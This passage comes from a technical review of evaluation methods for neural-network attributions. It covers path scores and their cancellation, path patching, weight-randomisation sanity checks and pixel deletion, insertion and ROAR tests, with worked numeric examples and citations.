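| Neuron score | 6 | 4 | −5 | 1 | 6 |

The bottom row contains the contributions from the earlier table, and the right-hand column contains the integrated-gradients heatmap. Neither shows that x₁ contributes +4 through A and −4 through C. These two contributions cancel, which is why the pathway gradient was zero at the first pixel when the pathway consisted of A and C.

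The formula in the 2026 paper had already appeared in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (Lu, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020), which also required the scores of all paths from an input to add up to the input's score. Lu, Mardziel and colleagues studied how a language model chooses between "run" and "runs". One path from the subject carried the most support for the correct verb, and a similar path from a noun between the subject and the verb could support the wrong one. When they replaced the signals on that second path with average values, accuracy on one set of sentences rose from 87% to 93%. Liu and colleagues add a comparison of the totals for neurons, connections and paths, and a way to find the strongest paths without listing them all.

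### Searching for the strongest paths

Lu and colleagues computed every path, about 40,000 of them, and *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (2023) notes that this only works for networks with very few paths. A network for 28-by-28-pixel digits with three hidden layers of 128 neurons has 1.6 billion. Liu and colleagues use a best-first search, which returns the k paths with the largest absolute scores:

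1. Divide the fade into steps. For each step and neuron, work backwards from the output to find the largest product of derivatives, ignoring signs, on any route from that neuron to the output.
2. Start a queue of unfinished paths. Give each one an upper limit on the score of any full path that begins with it, by combining the derivatives so far with the largest product from step 1.
3. Take the unfinished path with the highest limit and extend it to every neuron in the next layer. Put the results back in the queue, each with its new limit, or with its exact absolute score if it has reached the output.
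4. When a finished path comes to the top of the queue, return it. Stop after k paths.

Extending a path never raises its limit, so a finished path at the top of the queue is at least as strong as any path still in it. The result is therefore exact for the chosen number of steps. The search found the 100,000 strongest of about 10²⁸ paths in a 12-layer network in 11 minutes on a laptop, but it has no worst-case guarantee, and memory use peaked at 80 GB.

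Building paths from the most important neurons in each layer is a poor way to find the strongest paths. In a three-layer network, this approach had to list about 10,000 times as many paths as requested before it found all the strongest ones.

Liu and colleagues also describe the network's computation as sparser across paths than across neurons, because less than 0.1% of the paths accounted for half the change in output, compared with almost 10% of the neurons in a layer. But 0.1% of the paths is 1.6 million paths, while 10% of a layer is 13 neurons. Even if the strongest paths are accurate, there are far too many to read.

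### Paths that cancel

Liu and colleagues illustrate cancellation with a small model that computes d = a + b − ab. Both inputs feed the output directly and also feed a hidden neuron c = ab, which the model subtracts from a + b. When the inputs change from a reference of a = b = 0 to a = 1 and b = 2, the output goes from 0 to 1.

The direct paths from a and b score 1 and 2. On the path from a through c, the derivative of the output with respect to c is −1, and the derivative of c with respect to a is b, which grows from 0 to 2 during the fade. Their product averages −1, and a changes by 1, so the path scores −1. On the path from b through c, the product averages −½ and b changes by 2, so this path also scores −1. The four scores add up to 1 − 1 − 1 + 2 = 1, which equals the change in the output. Input a scores 1 − 1 = 0, although both of its paths are active.

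The same thing happens in trained networks. Liu and colleagues trained a three-layer network on the MNIST handwritten digits and picked a neuron in the first hidden layer that was often active but whose activation was a poor indicator of its contribution. They call this neuron "silent", although its activation is not zero. On pictures of a 3, it was active but contributed almost nothing to the logit for 3. There are 128 × 128 = 16,384 paths from the neuron to that logit, and their positive and negative scores almost cancelled. The positive and negative totals were about as large as those for the logits for 8 and 9, on which the neuron had a strong net effect. Some second-layer neurons also had almost no net effect on the paths from this neuron, either because strong paths cancelled or because every path was weak, and these cases cannot be distinguished by a neuron's score.

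They chose this neuron because it suited the question, but they also measured all 128 neurons in the layer for every combination of digit and logit. For each, they divided the sum of the scores' absolute values by the absolute value of the net score. This ratio was about three times as large for paths as for single connections, and nearly the same in three networks trained from different starting weights. Part of the result is arithmetic, since splitting scores into smaller parts can never reduce the sum of their absolute values. The factor of three is empirical, and repeating the measurement on an untrained network would show how much of it comes from training.

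Liu and colleagues also applied the method to the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Each block of this network has 12 attention heads and a direct connection, the residual stream, that carries information past them. Using 50 pictures of pill bottles, they grouped the paths by whether each one went through a head or bypassed the heads in blocks 3 and 9. Paths that went through a head in only one of these blocks contributed most. Paths that went through heads in both had a small total contribution, made up of positive and negative parts that varied in size, and sometimes in sign, from picture to picture. A pathway averaged over a whole class could miss such interactions. Liu and colleagues do not claim to know what the patterns mean.

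### Path patching

Path patching measures a path's effect by changing its signal. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used an early form to study which attention heads in a language model affect each other directly. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended it to any set of paths. The tester rewrites the network so that every path has its own copy of the input, then replaces the chosen path's copy with a counterfactual input, such as another picture, and leaves the other copies unchanged. The change in output is the path's patching effect.

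In the small model, using separate copies of a and b for each path turns the formula into a₁ + b₁ − a₂b₂. The effect of patching a path through c depends on the value the other path through c carries. The table gives the effect when only that path is replaced ("remove one") and when it is replaced after all the others ("keep one"). The counterfactual input is zero.

| Path | Path contribution | Remove one | Keep one |
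|---|---|---|---|
| a → d | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a → c → d | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| b → c → d | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| b → d | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 1 | −1 | 3 |

The output changes by 1, and only the path contributions add up to that change. In this model they equal the Shapley values, which average a path's patching effect over the possible combinations of other replaced paths. In a linear network, a path's effect does not depend on the other paths, so path contribution and patching agree exactly if the counterfactual input is the reference image. In other networks, including those with ReLU, the two can differ.

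Liu and colleagues patched the MNIST neuron's 100 strongest paths in 3,001 situations, randomly setting other neurons in the layer to their values on the black reference. The paths' contributions were close to the patching effects, and the gap was often much smaller than the variation between situations. Patching all the positive paths together, or all the negative ones, also changed the output by about the sum of their scores. This is better evidence for the method than the fact that its scores add up exactly, though it comes from one neuron in a small network.

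Patching can also miss paths whose effects cancel. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues usually replace all the paths thought to be unimportant and check that the output stays the same. Replacing a set of strong paths that cancel also leaves the output unchanged, which they list as a limitation of the method. Patching the positive and negative paths separately avoids this problem. Another option is to change a neuron twice, holding one route fixed the second time, and attribute the lost effect to that route. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) did this in a language model in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*.

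### What an exact sum proves

A complete explanation accounts for the whole change in output, but this does not show that it is faithful. A map that gives every pixel an equal share of the change is also complete, yet it doesn't show which parts of the picture mattered. The path scores add up because of the chain rule, which also holds for random weights. Similarly, *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) uses an assumed model of how the inputs affect one another, and its proof of completeness works for any differentiable model of those effects, however inaccurate.

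In the small model, input a scores 0, but setting a to zero would raise the output from 1 to 2. So even though the sum is exact, the score for a does not correctly predict the effect of removing a.

The score also depends on the line between the reference and the input. Input a scores 1 if it rises to 1 before b starts to change, −1 if b rises first, and 0 along the straight line, but the total is always 1. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, show that, in general, changing the line only moves credit between inputs, and only if they interact, while changing the reference can change the total. In their tests on three image datasets, averaging integrated gradients over several random-noise references ranked first among 15 methods on seven of nine measures. Integrated gradients with a black reference is just as complete, so completeness cannot explain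 the difference.

Adding more formal requirements doesn't settle how to assign the scores. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that completeness, linearity and a zero score for unused inputs together force the scores to be close to gradient times input when the network is nearly linear. Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider this combination too restrictive. Sarpong and Commey note that the proofs that single out integrated gradients fix the type of attribution and the line of integration in advance.

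*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) goes further, with a theorem that covers every complete and linear attribution method, including integrated gradients. For almost any behaviour near the picture and any score for a pixel, some network has both. In the worst case, therefore, someone who sees only the score can do no better than guess whether a small change to that pixel would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. In the one-input function from the first section, for example, the input rightly scores 1 at x = 2, even though a small change there does not affect the output.

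The theorem concerns the worst case among all possible networks, so trained networks might behave better. But in tests on three image datasets, integrated gradients performed close to chance, and the plain gradient did no better. These tests changed one pixel at a time, which is a harder test than changing patches, as most heatmap tests do.

### Black, grey, white and average references

Liu and colleagues repeated their analysis of the MNIST neuron with four reference images: black, grey, white and the average of all the validation digits. The positive and negative totals hardly changed, so the cancellation did not depend on the black reference, though the neuron's small net score did vary. The 10, 100 or 1,000 strongest paths found with the black reference generally overlapped by more than 80% with those found with each of the other references. On most pictures, almost all paths kept their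 sign.

On a few pictures, almost all paths changed sign at once. The neuron was only weakly active on these pictures, and its activation was between its values on the two references, so it rose during one fade and fell during the other. The ranking and sign comparisons leave out 452 to 486 of the 1,012 pictures, depending on the reference, because the neuron was inactive throughout the fade.

These paths start at the neuron and add up the influence of all the pixels, so their stability is weak evidence about the scores of single pixels, such as black pixels, which always score zero when the reference is black.

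The number of integration steps also matters. With only 8 steps, the path scores already summed to within 1% of the change in output, but every path from the neuron scored exactly zero on 179 pictures. With 16 steps, this happened on only 38 pictures. With 64 steps, the strongest paths overlapped by more than 90% with those found using 512 steps on the vast majority of pictures. The number of steps therefore needs to be high enough for the individual scores to settle, even if the sum is already accurate.

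## Checking that an explanation depends on the trained weights

A heatmap method will still produce a map for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, and that network's path scores will still add up exactly. If the method produces similar maps for the random and trained networks, its maps cannot show what the trained network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, one that randomises the weights and one that randomises the training labels.

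### The procedure

The weight test needs a trained network and a set of images.

1. Compute a heatmap for each image on the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random values.
3. Compute the heatmaps again, for the same images and classes, and measure how similar they are to the originals.
4. Randomise the next layer down as well and repeat step 3, until the whole network is random.

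This version is called cascading randomisation. In the single-layer version, the tester randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others trained, to find out which layers the map depends on. Adebayo and colleagues ran both versions on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that they randomised in 17 blocks, and on small networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution and got the same results with a uniform distribution.

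For the label test, the tester trains a second network of the same design on the same pictures, but with the labels shuffled. This network can do well on its training pictures only by memorising them. Adebayo and colleagues trained theirs to over 95% accuracy on the training pictures, while accuracy on new pictures stayed at chance. They compared the two networks' maps for the same test pictures. If a method's maps do not change between the two networks, they do not reflect the relationship between pictures and correct labels.

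They used four measures of similarity:

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Signed rank correlation | The order of the pixels from most negative to most positive score |
| Absolute rank correlation | The order of the pixels by the size of their scores, ignoring sign |
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | Average, contrast and pattern within small windows of the two maps |
| Gradient-histogram correlation | The directions of the edges in each part of the two maps |

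The rank correlation between the original and randomised maps can change greatly depending on whether it uses signed or absolute scores. If randomising the weights flips the sign of every score in a map, the correlation is −1 with signed scores but 1 with absolute scores.

Adebayo and colleagues calibrated the measures by comparing gradient maps of 50 ImageNet pictures with random noise. All four average scores were within 0.002 of zero. Unrelated noisy maps should therefore score near zero, but two unrelated smooth maps may score much higher.

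### Which maps changed

Guided backpropagation failed most clearly. Its maps hardly changed at any stage of the cascade. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided-backpropagation map. In a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, the guided-backpropagation maps before and after full randomisation were "virtually indistinguishable". Khakzar and colleagues list other methods with the same problem, including deconvolution and one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation.

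The input gradient passed. Adebayo and colleagues also passed Grad-CAM, although its SSIM stayed about as high as that of guided backpropagation.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks had been randomized, and the absolute rank correlation stayed high. But the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The maps still marked many of the same pixels, but the pattern of which ones counted for the class and which against it had changed. Someone who looks only at absolute values would miss this change.

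The label test gave similar results. For the network trained on shuffled labels, the gradient changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a digit. With integrated gradients, many signs changed but the digit remained easy to see.

### Why guided backpropagation looks convincing

Even a random filter can produce a map that outlines objects. Adebayo and colleagues showed this with a network that has one convolutional filter, a ReLU and a final sum. A one-dimensional version is easy to work out by hand. The input is a row of dark pixels followed by bright ones, continuing unchanged at both ends, and an arbitrary filter multiplies three neighbouring pixels by 2, −3 and 2.

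| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Filter output before the ReLU | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | −7 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Gradient at the pixel | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 4 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Each pixel feeds three filter outputs, and its gradient is the sum of the weights that connect it to the active ones. Away from the edge, all three are active, so the gradient is 2 − 3 + 2 = 1 whether the pixels are dark or bright. The one inactive output removes a different weight from the sum for each of the three pixels around the edge. The map therefore marks the edge even though the filter is untrained. Guided backpropagation gives the same map here because there are no negative signals to discard.

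In a deep network, later layers send both positive and negative signals back to the neurons that respond to edges. Random weights scramble the signs, so the gradient map turns into noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative signals at each ReLU, so the scrambling has less effect and the edges can survive. This explanation fits a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues, which Adebayo and colleagues cite. Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input picture.

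It also fits a result in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023). One of the detectors tested, EfficientDet-D0, has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation works like the ordinary gradient on it, and the guided backpropagation maps did become noisy after randomisation.

People find the outlines convincing because they usually belong to the object named in the label. An edge detector produces similar pictures without using a classifier.

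### The choice of task

A correct map can also stay the same when the weights are randomised. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture. A trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit, in which case a correct map would highlight it for both. Many ImageNet pictures also have one centred object, so the same may happen with them.

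They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of what a network with random weights responds to. In the first task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which pictures were incomplete. In the second, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. In the third, they put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label.

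Guided backpropagation passed on all three tasks. Its maps for the trained networks differed visibly from those for random networks, and in the second and third tasks they highlighted the object that determined the label. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the original failure may have come from the task, and that a careful version of the test may be too weak to distinguish between the methods.

Their evidence consists of example maps, which show that guided backpropagation can depend on the weights but not how reliably it does. The original result still matters when explaining an ordinary classifier of centred objects, because a guided-backpropagation map of such pictures does not show whether the network has learned anything.

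### Input multipliers and similarity measures

Integrated gradients uses a multiplier, the difference between the picture and the reference image. This multiplier does not depend on the weights, so it carries the picture's structure into every map. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated the cascade on an Inception network with and without the multiplier. Without it, the maps looked random from the third randomised layer on, and the SSIM was about half as high.

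Signed rank correlation was close to zero for both versions once the last layer was random, so integrated gradients passes with this measure but fails with another. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplier. They also say that the result can depend on how the new weights are drawn, but they used only one scheme, and Adebayo and colleagues got consistent results with the two distributions they tried. There is little evidence here that a different initialisation would change the outcome.

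An artefact can also keep SSIM high. When Padmanabhan and colleagues randomised weights in Faster R-CNN, another object detector, guided backpropagation produced a checkerboard pattern. The pattern shifted across the picture as they randomised more of them, but SSIM stayed high because the texture was similar.

Cosine similarity has a related weakness for smooth maps without negative values. Two maps with the values (10, 11) and (11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.995, although they rank the pixels in opposite order. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports an example from a vision transformer with built-in explanations. After full randomisation, the cosine similarity was still 0.963, but only 10.9% of the top tenth of patches were the same, close to the 10% expected by chance.

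### Noise and the layers that stay trained

Heatmap methods that do badly in the weight test can do well in other tests. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, compared the weight test with a blurring test on three ImageNet classifiers. In the blurring test, they blurred the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image and measured how far the prediction fell. Averaged over 1,000 images, guided backpropagation did worse than the gradient and integrated gradients in the weight test, but clearly better in the blurring test.

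Part of the explanation is that noise lowers the similarity. SSIM is the product of two factors. One compares the average scores of two patches, A and B, at the same place in the two maps. The other compares their patterns:

$$\frac{c + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{c + \mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B)}$$

Here cov is the covariance of the two patches, var is the variance of each, and c is a small constant. If the scores are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the SSIM. A method that ignored the network and drew new random scores every time would therefore get a nearly perfect result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so gradient maps have an advantage over smoother ones.

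The other part of the explanation is that the cascade starts at the top and leaves the lower layers trained until late. If those layers do not respond to a pixel, the layers above them cannot either, whatever their weights, so a faithful map has to give that pixel a low score both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues kept VGG16 unchanged up to layer 12 and randomised the rest five times. Lake surfaces and grass stayed irrelevant, and the outline of a fish remained visible.

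Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two equally large groups of neurons feed into another neuron through random weights, and every neuron in the first group is at least five times as active as any in the second. A theorem in the paper implies that, if the first group's total contribution is positive, the second group's total contribution exceeds it at most 6% of the time.

Residual networks such as ResNet have connections that skip layers. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer in ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits were still clearly correlated with their original values. A faithful map should not change completely unless the prediction does.

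They agree with Adebayo and colleagues that an explanation should depend on the weights. But they argue that the similarity score can show only whether randomisation has an effect and cannot rank the methods that pass.

### Revised tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two revisions to the test. One, the smooth version, averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture before comparing, and randomises the network from the bottom up. This removes much of the advantage of noisy maps. Gradient-based methods had a much higher SSIM than in the original test, while guided backpropagation was barely affected. In VGG16, the largest gap between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34.

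The efficient version does not compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of each map into B bins, calculates the entropy ξ, and measures how much this rises when the whole network becomes random:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i\log p_i$$

Here e is the original map, ê is the map after randomisation, and p_i is the share of pixels in bin i. A positive q means the scores have become more evenly spread over the bins. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient on this test, the reverse of the original finding.

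The efficient version has its own weakness, because the entropy does not depend on where the scores are. If randomisation moved every score to a different pixel, the map would be completely different but q would be zero. Random maps, included as a control, did not always rank last. Hedström and colleagues also scored the reliability of the tests themselves, with 1 as a perfect score. The original and both revisions scored between 0.52 and 0.74. All the heatmap methods they tried, including guided backpropagation, changed to some degree, so they all passed when the test was treated as yes-or-no.

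Later papers have used both the original and the revised tests. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) used the efficient version on satellite and aerial images. It also compared the target class's map with another class's map to check that a map depends on the class it is supposed to explain. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) used top-down randomisation only as a complementary diagnostic because of Binder and colleagues' objections, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes that similarity scores from top-down randomisation can be deceptively high.

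*FedXCrop* (2026) shows why the depth of randomisation matters. It used rank correlation to test maps for a crop-disease classifier on 40 pictures of apple leaves.

| Layers with random weights | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Final classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Final classifier and last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Next group of blocks as well | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

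SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of a picture. Its maps barely changed until the randomisation reached the middle of the network, and *FedXCrop* counts this as a partial failure. The objections by Binder and colleagues apply here, because the lower layers were still trained at that point, so some similarity was to be expected. The last row does not have this problem, but without knowing the correlation for unrelated maps, it is hard to tell how much of the 0.26 comes from the picture.

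Results from randomising a single layer are even harder to interpret. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tested an explanation of how similar a network finds two pictures, one of a bee and one of a fly. The correlation was as high as 0.92 with one layer randomised, but never above 0.30 in cascades from the top or the bottom. A high value for a single layer may just mean that the layer had little effect on the result.

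### A defensible form of the test

These objections leave a narrower test, with a yes-or-no result.

1. Randomise the whole network, with several random draws. Add a bottom-up cascade if it matters which layers the map depends on.
2. Check that the logits have changed. If they have not, the map has no reason to change.
3. Test the map in the form that users will see, with or without signs, and also without any input multiplier.
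4. Use at least two measures, such as rank correlation and the overlap of the top 10% of pixels.
5. Find the chance level for each method by comparing the trained network's map for one picture with the random network's map for another.
6. Compare the trained network's maps for slightly noisy copies of the same picture. If these differ as much as the maps before and after randomisation, noise could explain the whole change.

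A map that fails this test is insensitive to what the network learned, at least on the pictures tested. If a random network might reasonably use the same pixels, a task like those of Yona and Greenfeld can show whether the method or the pictures caused the failure. Passing means only that the map depends on the weights, as noise computed from them also would. Sarpong and Commey likewise call the weight and label tests necessary but not sufficient.

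Zhang and McMillan ran a cascade on heatmaps that they had optimised under a limit on changes in hidden activity, but they show the result for a single picture, so it is only an illustration. The shape of a sea lion disappeared before the fine edges did, as expected when the lower layers stay trained longest.

### Applying the test to a pathway

For pathways, the natural measure of similarity is Jaccard overlap: the number of units in both selections divided by the number in at least one. Khakzar and colleagues used it to compare pathways from different selection methods. To test one method, select a pathway P in the trained network, randomise the weights, select a pathway Q for the same picture with the same rule, and compute

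$$J(P,Q) = \frac{|P\cap Q|}{|P\cup Q|}$$

If P and Q are independent and each contains 10% of the neurons, they share 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of all neurons on average. Together they cover 10% + 10% − 1% = 19%. The chance level is therefore 0.01/0.19, or about 0.05. For two selections of 30%, it is 0.09/0.51, or about 0.18.

This assumes that every neuron is equally likely to be selected, which is rarely true. Suppose a network has two equally large layers and both selections take 20% of the first and nothing from the second. Each still contains 10% of all neurons, but the chance level rises to 0.04/0.36, or about 0.11. Silent neurons also raise the chance level. If the same 40% of neurons are active in both networks and the rule selects only active neurons, a selection of 10% of all neurons takes a quarter of the active ones, and the chance level is about 0.14. A fair control therefore selects at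 random from the active neurons, taking the same number from each layer as the real pathways do.

Overlap is more informative in the layers below the randomised part than in the randomised layers themselves. A channel with new weights no longer detects the same feature, so almost any rule will select different channels in the randomised layers. In the layers below, the activations are unchanged and only the way later layers use them is different. A rule that ranks neurons by activation alone will therefore select the same neurons there, with an overlap of 1, which shows that it ignores what later layers do with a neuron's output.

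A contribution score should give a lower overlap than the activation ranking, but probably a higher one than the random control, since strongly active neurons often remain influential after randomisation.

A random selection would pass this test too. Repeating the selection on the trained network detects this, because two random selections will overlap no more than expected by chance. The repeat is particularly important for distillation guided routing with random starting gates, where the pathway can change even if the weights do not. For methods that train a second network to predict the pathway, such as GEN-CNP, the tester should retrain that network for the randomised classifier. Otherwise, the result may only show how the second network responds to unfamiliar activations.

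### The result for pathway gradients

Khakzar and colleagues applied the weight test to pathway gradients, the heatmaps they obtain by freezing all neurons outside the pathway. They randomised ResNet-50's layers successively from last to first, using 1,000 ImageNet images. The maps changed enough that they reported a confident pass for both of the contribution scores they used to select pathways.

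Grad-CAM also seemed sensitive, but they called the experiment unfair to it because its maps have so few dimensions. ResNet-50's last convolutional layer has a 7-by-7 grid for a standard 224-by-224-pixel picture, so Grad-CAM stretches 49 values over about 50,000 pixels. Neighbouring pixels in the stretched map have nearly the same score, which can make two unrelated maps look alike. Grad-CAM's similarity scores are therefore not directly comparable with those of a map that can vary from pixel to pixel.

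Passing this test rules out the failure seen in guided backpropagation, whose maps can stay largely unchanged when the network loses everything it has learned. But gradients, including the pathway gradient, pass this kind of test easily even when they are noisy. The result is also only weak evidence that the choice of pathway depends on the trained weights, because the heatmap would change with the weights even if the selected neurons stayed the same.

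## Removing and restoring pixels

A heatmap can depend on the trained weights and still mark the wrong pixels. The usual test is to change the pixels the heatmap ranks highest or lowest and run the classifier again.

### Insertion, deletion and least-relevant-first removal

The basic procedure has four steps.

1. Run the classifier on the clean picture and note the class with the highest probability.
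2. Rank the pixels by their heatmap scores.
3. Replace a fraction q of the pixels with those at the same positions in a reference image, and record the probability of the class from step 1.
4. Repeat step 3 for several values of q and average the probabilities.

The deletion test replaces the highest-ranked pixels first, so a low average is good. The insertion test starts from the reference image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a high average is good. Zhang and McMillan write the two scores as

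$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\phi(x\otimes u_q), \qquad \mathrm{Ins} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\phi(x\otimes l_q)$$

where φ is the class probability, x ⊗ S is the picture x with the pixels in S replaced, and Q is the list of fractions. The set u_q contains the highest-ranked fraction q of the pixels, and l_q the lowest-ranked fraction q.

Least-relevant-first removal replaces the lowest-ranked pixels first. If it uses the same reference image and steps as the insertion test, it produces the same pictures in reverse order. Some papers report the change in output instead of the output itself, in which case a lower score is better.

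Insertion and least-relevant-first removal test whether the marked pixels are sufficient for the prediction, while deletion tests whether they are necessary. In a photograph of two dogs, either dog may be enough for the label "dog". A map that marks only the left dog can do well on insertion but badly on deletion, because the right dog is still visible after the left one is removed. Sagemüller and Verdier (2022), in *Ablation Path Saliency*, searched for the pixels that preserve a class longest and for those whose removal changes the class soonest. The two searches often found different pixels.

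An average can also hide what happened along the way. Suppose a tester restores pixels in the order given by two heatmaps and records these probabilities:

| Pixels restored | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Map B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

The two maps have nearly equal scores, but their curves have different shapes. The probability climbs steadily with map A, while with map B it is already 0.6 after the first tenth of the pixels and doesn't rise over the next 40%. Map B may highlight a small region that contains most of the evidence. Or the reference image alone may already give a probability of about 0.6, as a lightly blurred picture might, in which case the first tenth added nothing either. Running the classifier on the reference image would show which explanation is correct.

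The choice of levels also affects the average. If the tester had stopped at 50%, the averages would have been 0.47 for map A and 0.60 for map B. From 50% upwards, they are 0.80 and 0.65, so it is better to publish the curves along with the average. The insertion score is also poor evidence that a heatmap is faithful if a program optimised the heatmap directly for that score.

### Settings that change the score

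The reference image matters most when it resembles the object. If a tester deletes a black dog in the snow by painting its pixels black, the dog hardly changes. A blurred reference image avoids this problem, but it shows coarse shapes before the tester restores any pixels. In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) found that heatmaps filled with random values had an average insertion score of 0.30 with a black reference image and 0.53 with a blurred one, over 15 combinations of network and dataset. A heatmap that scores 0.53 with a blurred reference image therefore does no better than chance, although the same score would be well above chance with a black one.

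The step size limits how much of the ranking the test can check. In a standard picture of about 50,000 pixels, ten equal steps replace about 5,000 at a time, and the order within each batch does not affect the result. The test also needs a rule for tied pixels, because Grad-CAM gives whole regions a score of zero and breaking such ties arbitrarily makes the result partly arbitrary. Sagemüller and Verdier replace all tied pixels at once.

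The output can be a probability, a logit or the log-odds, log p − log(1 − p). *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) uses log-odds. Probabilities give little weight to evidence lost while the classifier is still confident. If the first step of a deletion test lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.9 and the second lowers it to 0.5, the second drop in probability is more than four times as large as the first, but in log-odds the drops are 2.4 and 2.2.

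The procedure above follows the predicted class, but tests that measure accuracy over a whole dataset usually use the true label, so the two differ on misclassified pictures.

The tester needs the curve for a random pixel ranking as a baseline, whatever the settings. *EvalAttAI* (2023) used 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and counted a heatmap method as good on deletion only if accuracy fell much faster than with random removal, and as good on insertion only if accuracy rose much faster than with a random ranking. An edge detector is a useful second control because its output depends on the picture but not on the classifier.

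### Lost evidence or damage

The main objection to these tests is the validity problem from the first section. The classifier may fail on a half-erased photograph because the image looks unfamiliar, even if plenty of evidence remains.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.68% to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. But new networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the evidence was still in the images and the original network could not use it.

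They also built an artificial dataset in which only 4 of 16 features carried information about the label. The worst possible ranking puts the 12 useless features first, yet the trained model's accuracy fell quickly as they removed those features, so the deletion test made this ranking look informative.

Nieradzik and colleagues found signs of the same problem in ordinary pictures. If restoring pixels only adds evidence, the probability should never fall during an insertion test, but it fell in about a third of the steps. Some of these falls may be legitimate, since a restored region can contain evidence for another class. It is harder to explain why random heatmaps did slightly better than Grad-CAM on the deletion test, averaging 0.302 against 0.310 over the 15 combinations (lower is better).

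### Retraining on erased pictures

Hooker and colleagues responded with a test called remove and retrain, or ROAR.

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test picture.
2. In each picture, replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. For each of these levels, train a new network of the same design from random starting weights on the altered training pictures.
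4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. A larger fall counts in favour of the heatmap method.

The new network is trained on erased pictures, so they are no longer unlike its training data. On the artificial dataset, ROAR correctly gave the worst ranking a poor result, because accuracy did not fall until the test had removed all 12 useless features and started on the useful ones.

The researchers then tested 18 variants of heatmap methods on ImageNet, a collection of bird photographs and a collection of food photographs, training five new networks for each setting. Input gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than a random ranking at every level, and no better than an edge filter. Averaging maps over noisy copies of the picture, as SmoothGrad does, did not help. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squares of these maps, and VarGrad, which takes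 their variance, did far better than random.

ROAR doesn't test the classifier that the maps explain, so these results don't necessarily mean that most gradient maps are unfaithful. A faithfulness test should show what the original network used, but the accuracy in step 4 shows what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset.

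Suppose every horse picture in a dataset has the same watermark, and a classifier recognises horses only by that watermark. A faithful heatmap marks the watermark. ROAR erases it from every picture and trains a new network, which learns to recognise horses by their shape. Accuracy hardly falls, so the faithful heatmap gets a bad score. Deletion on the original classifier would have given the heatmap a good score, because that classifier uses no other evidence.

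ROAR can also give a good score to an unfaithful map. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives an example with two-pixel images, where the label always equals the first pixel. One model uses the first pixel, and a bad one uses the second. A map that always marks the first pixel is wrong about the bad model, but ROAR gives it the best possible score for both models, because erasing the first pixel destroys all information about the label.

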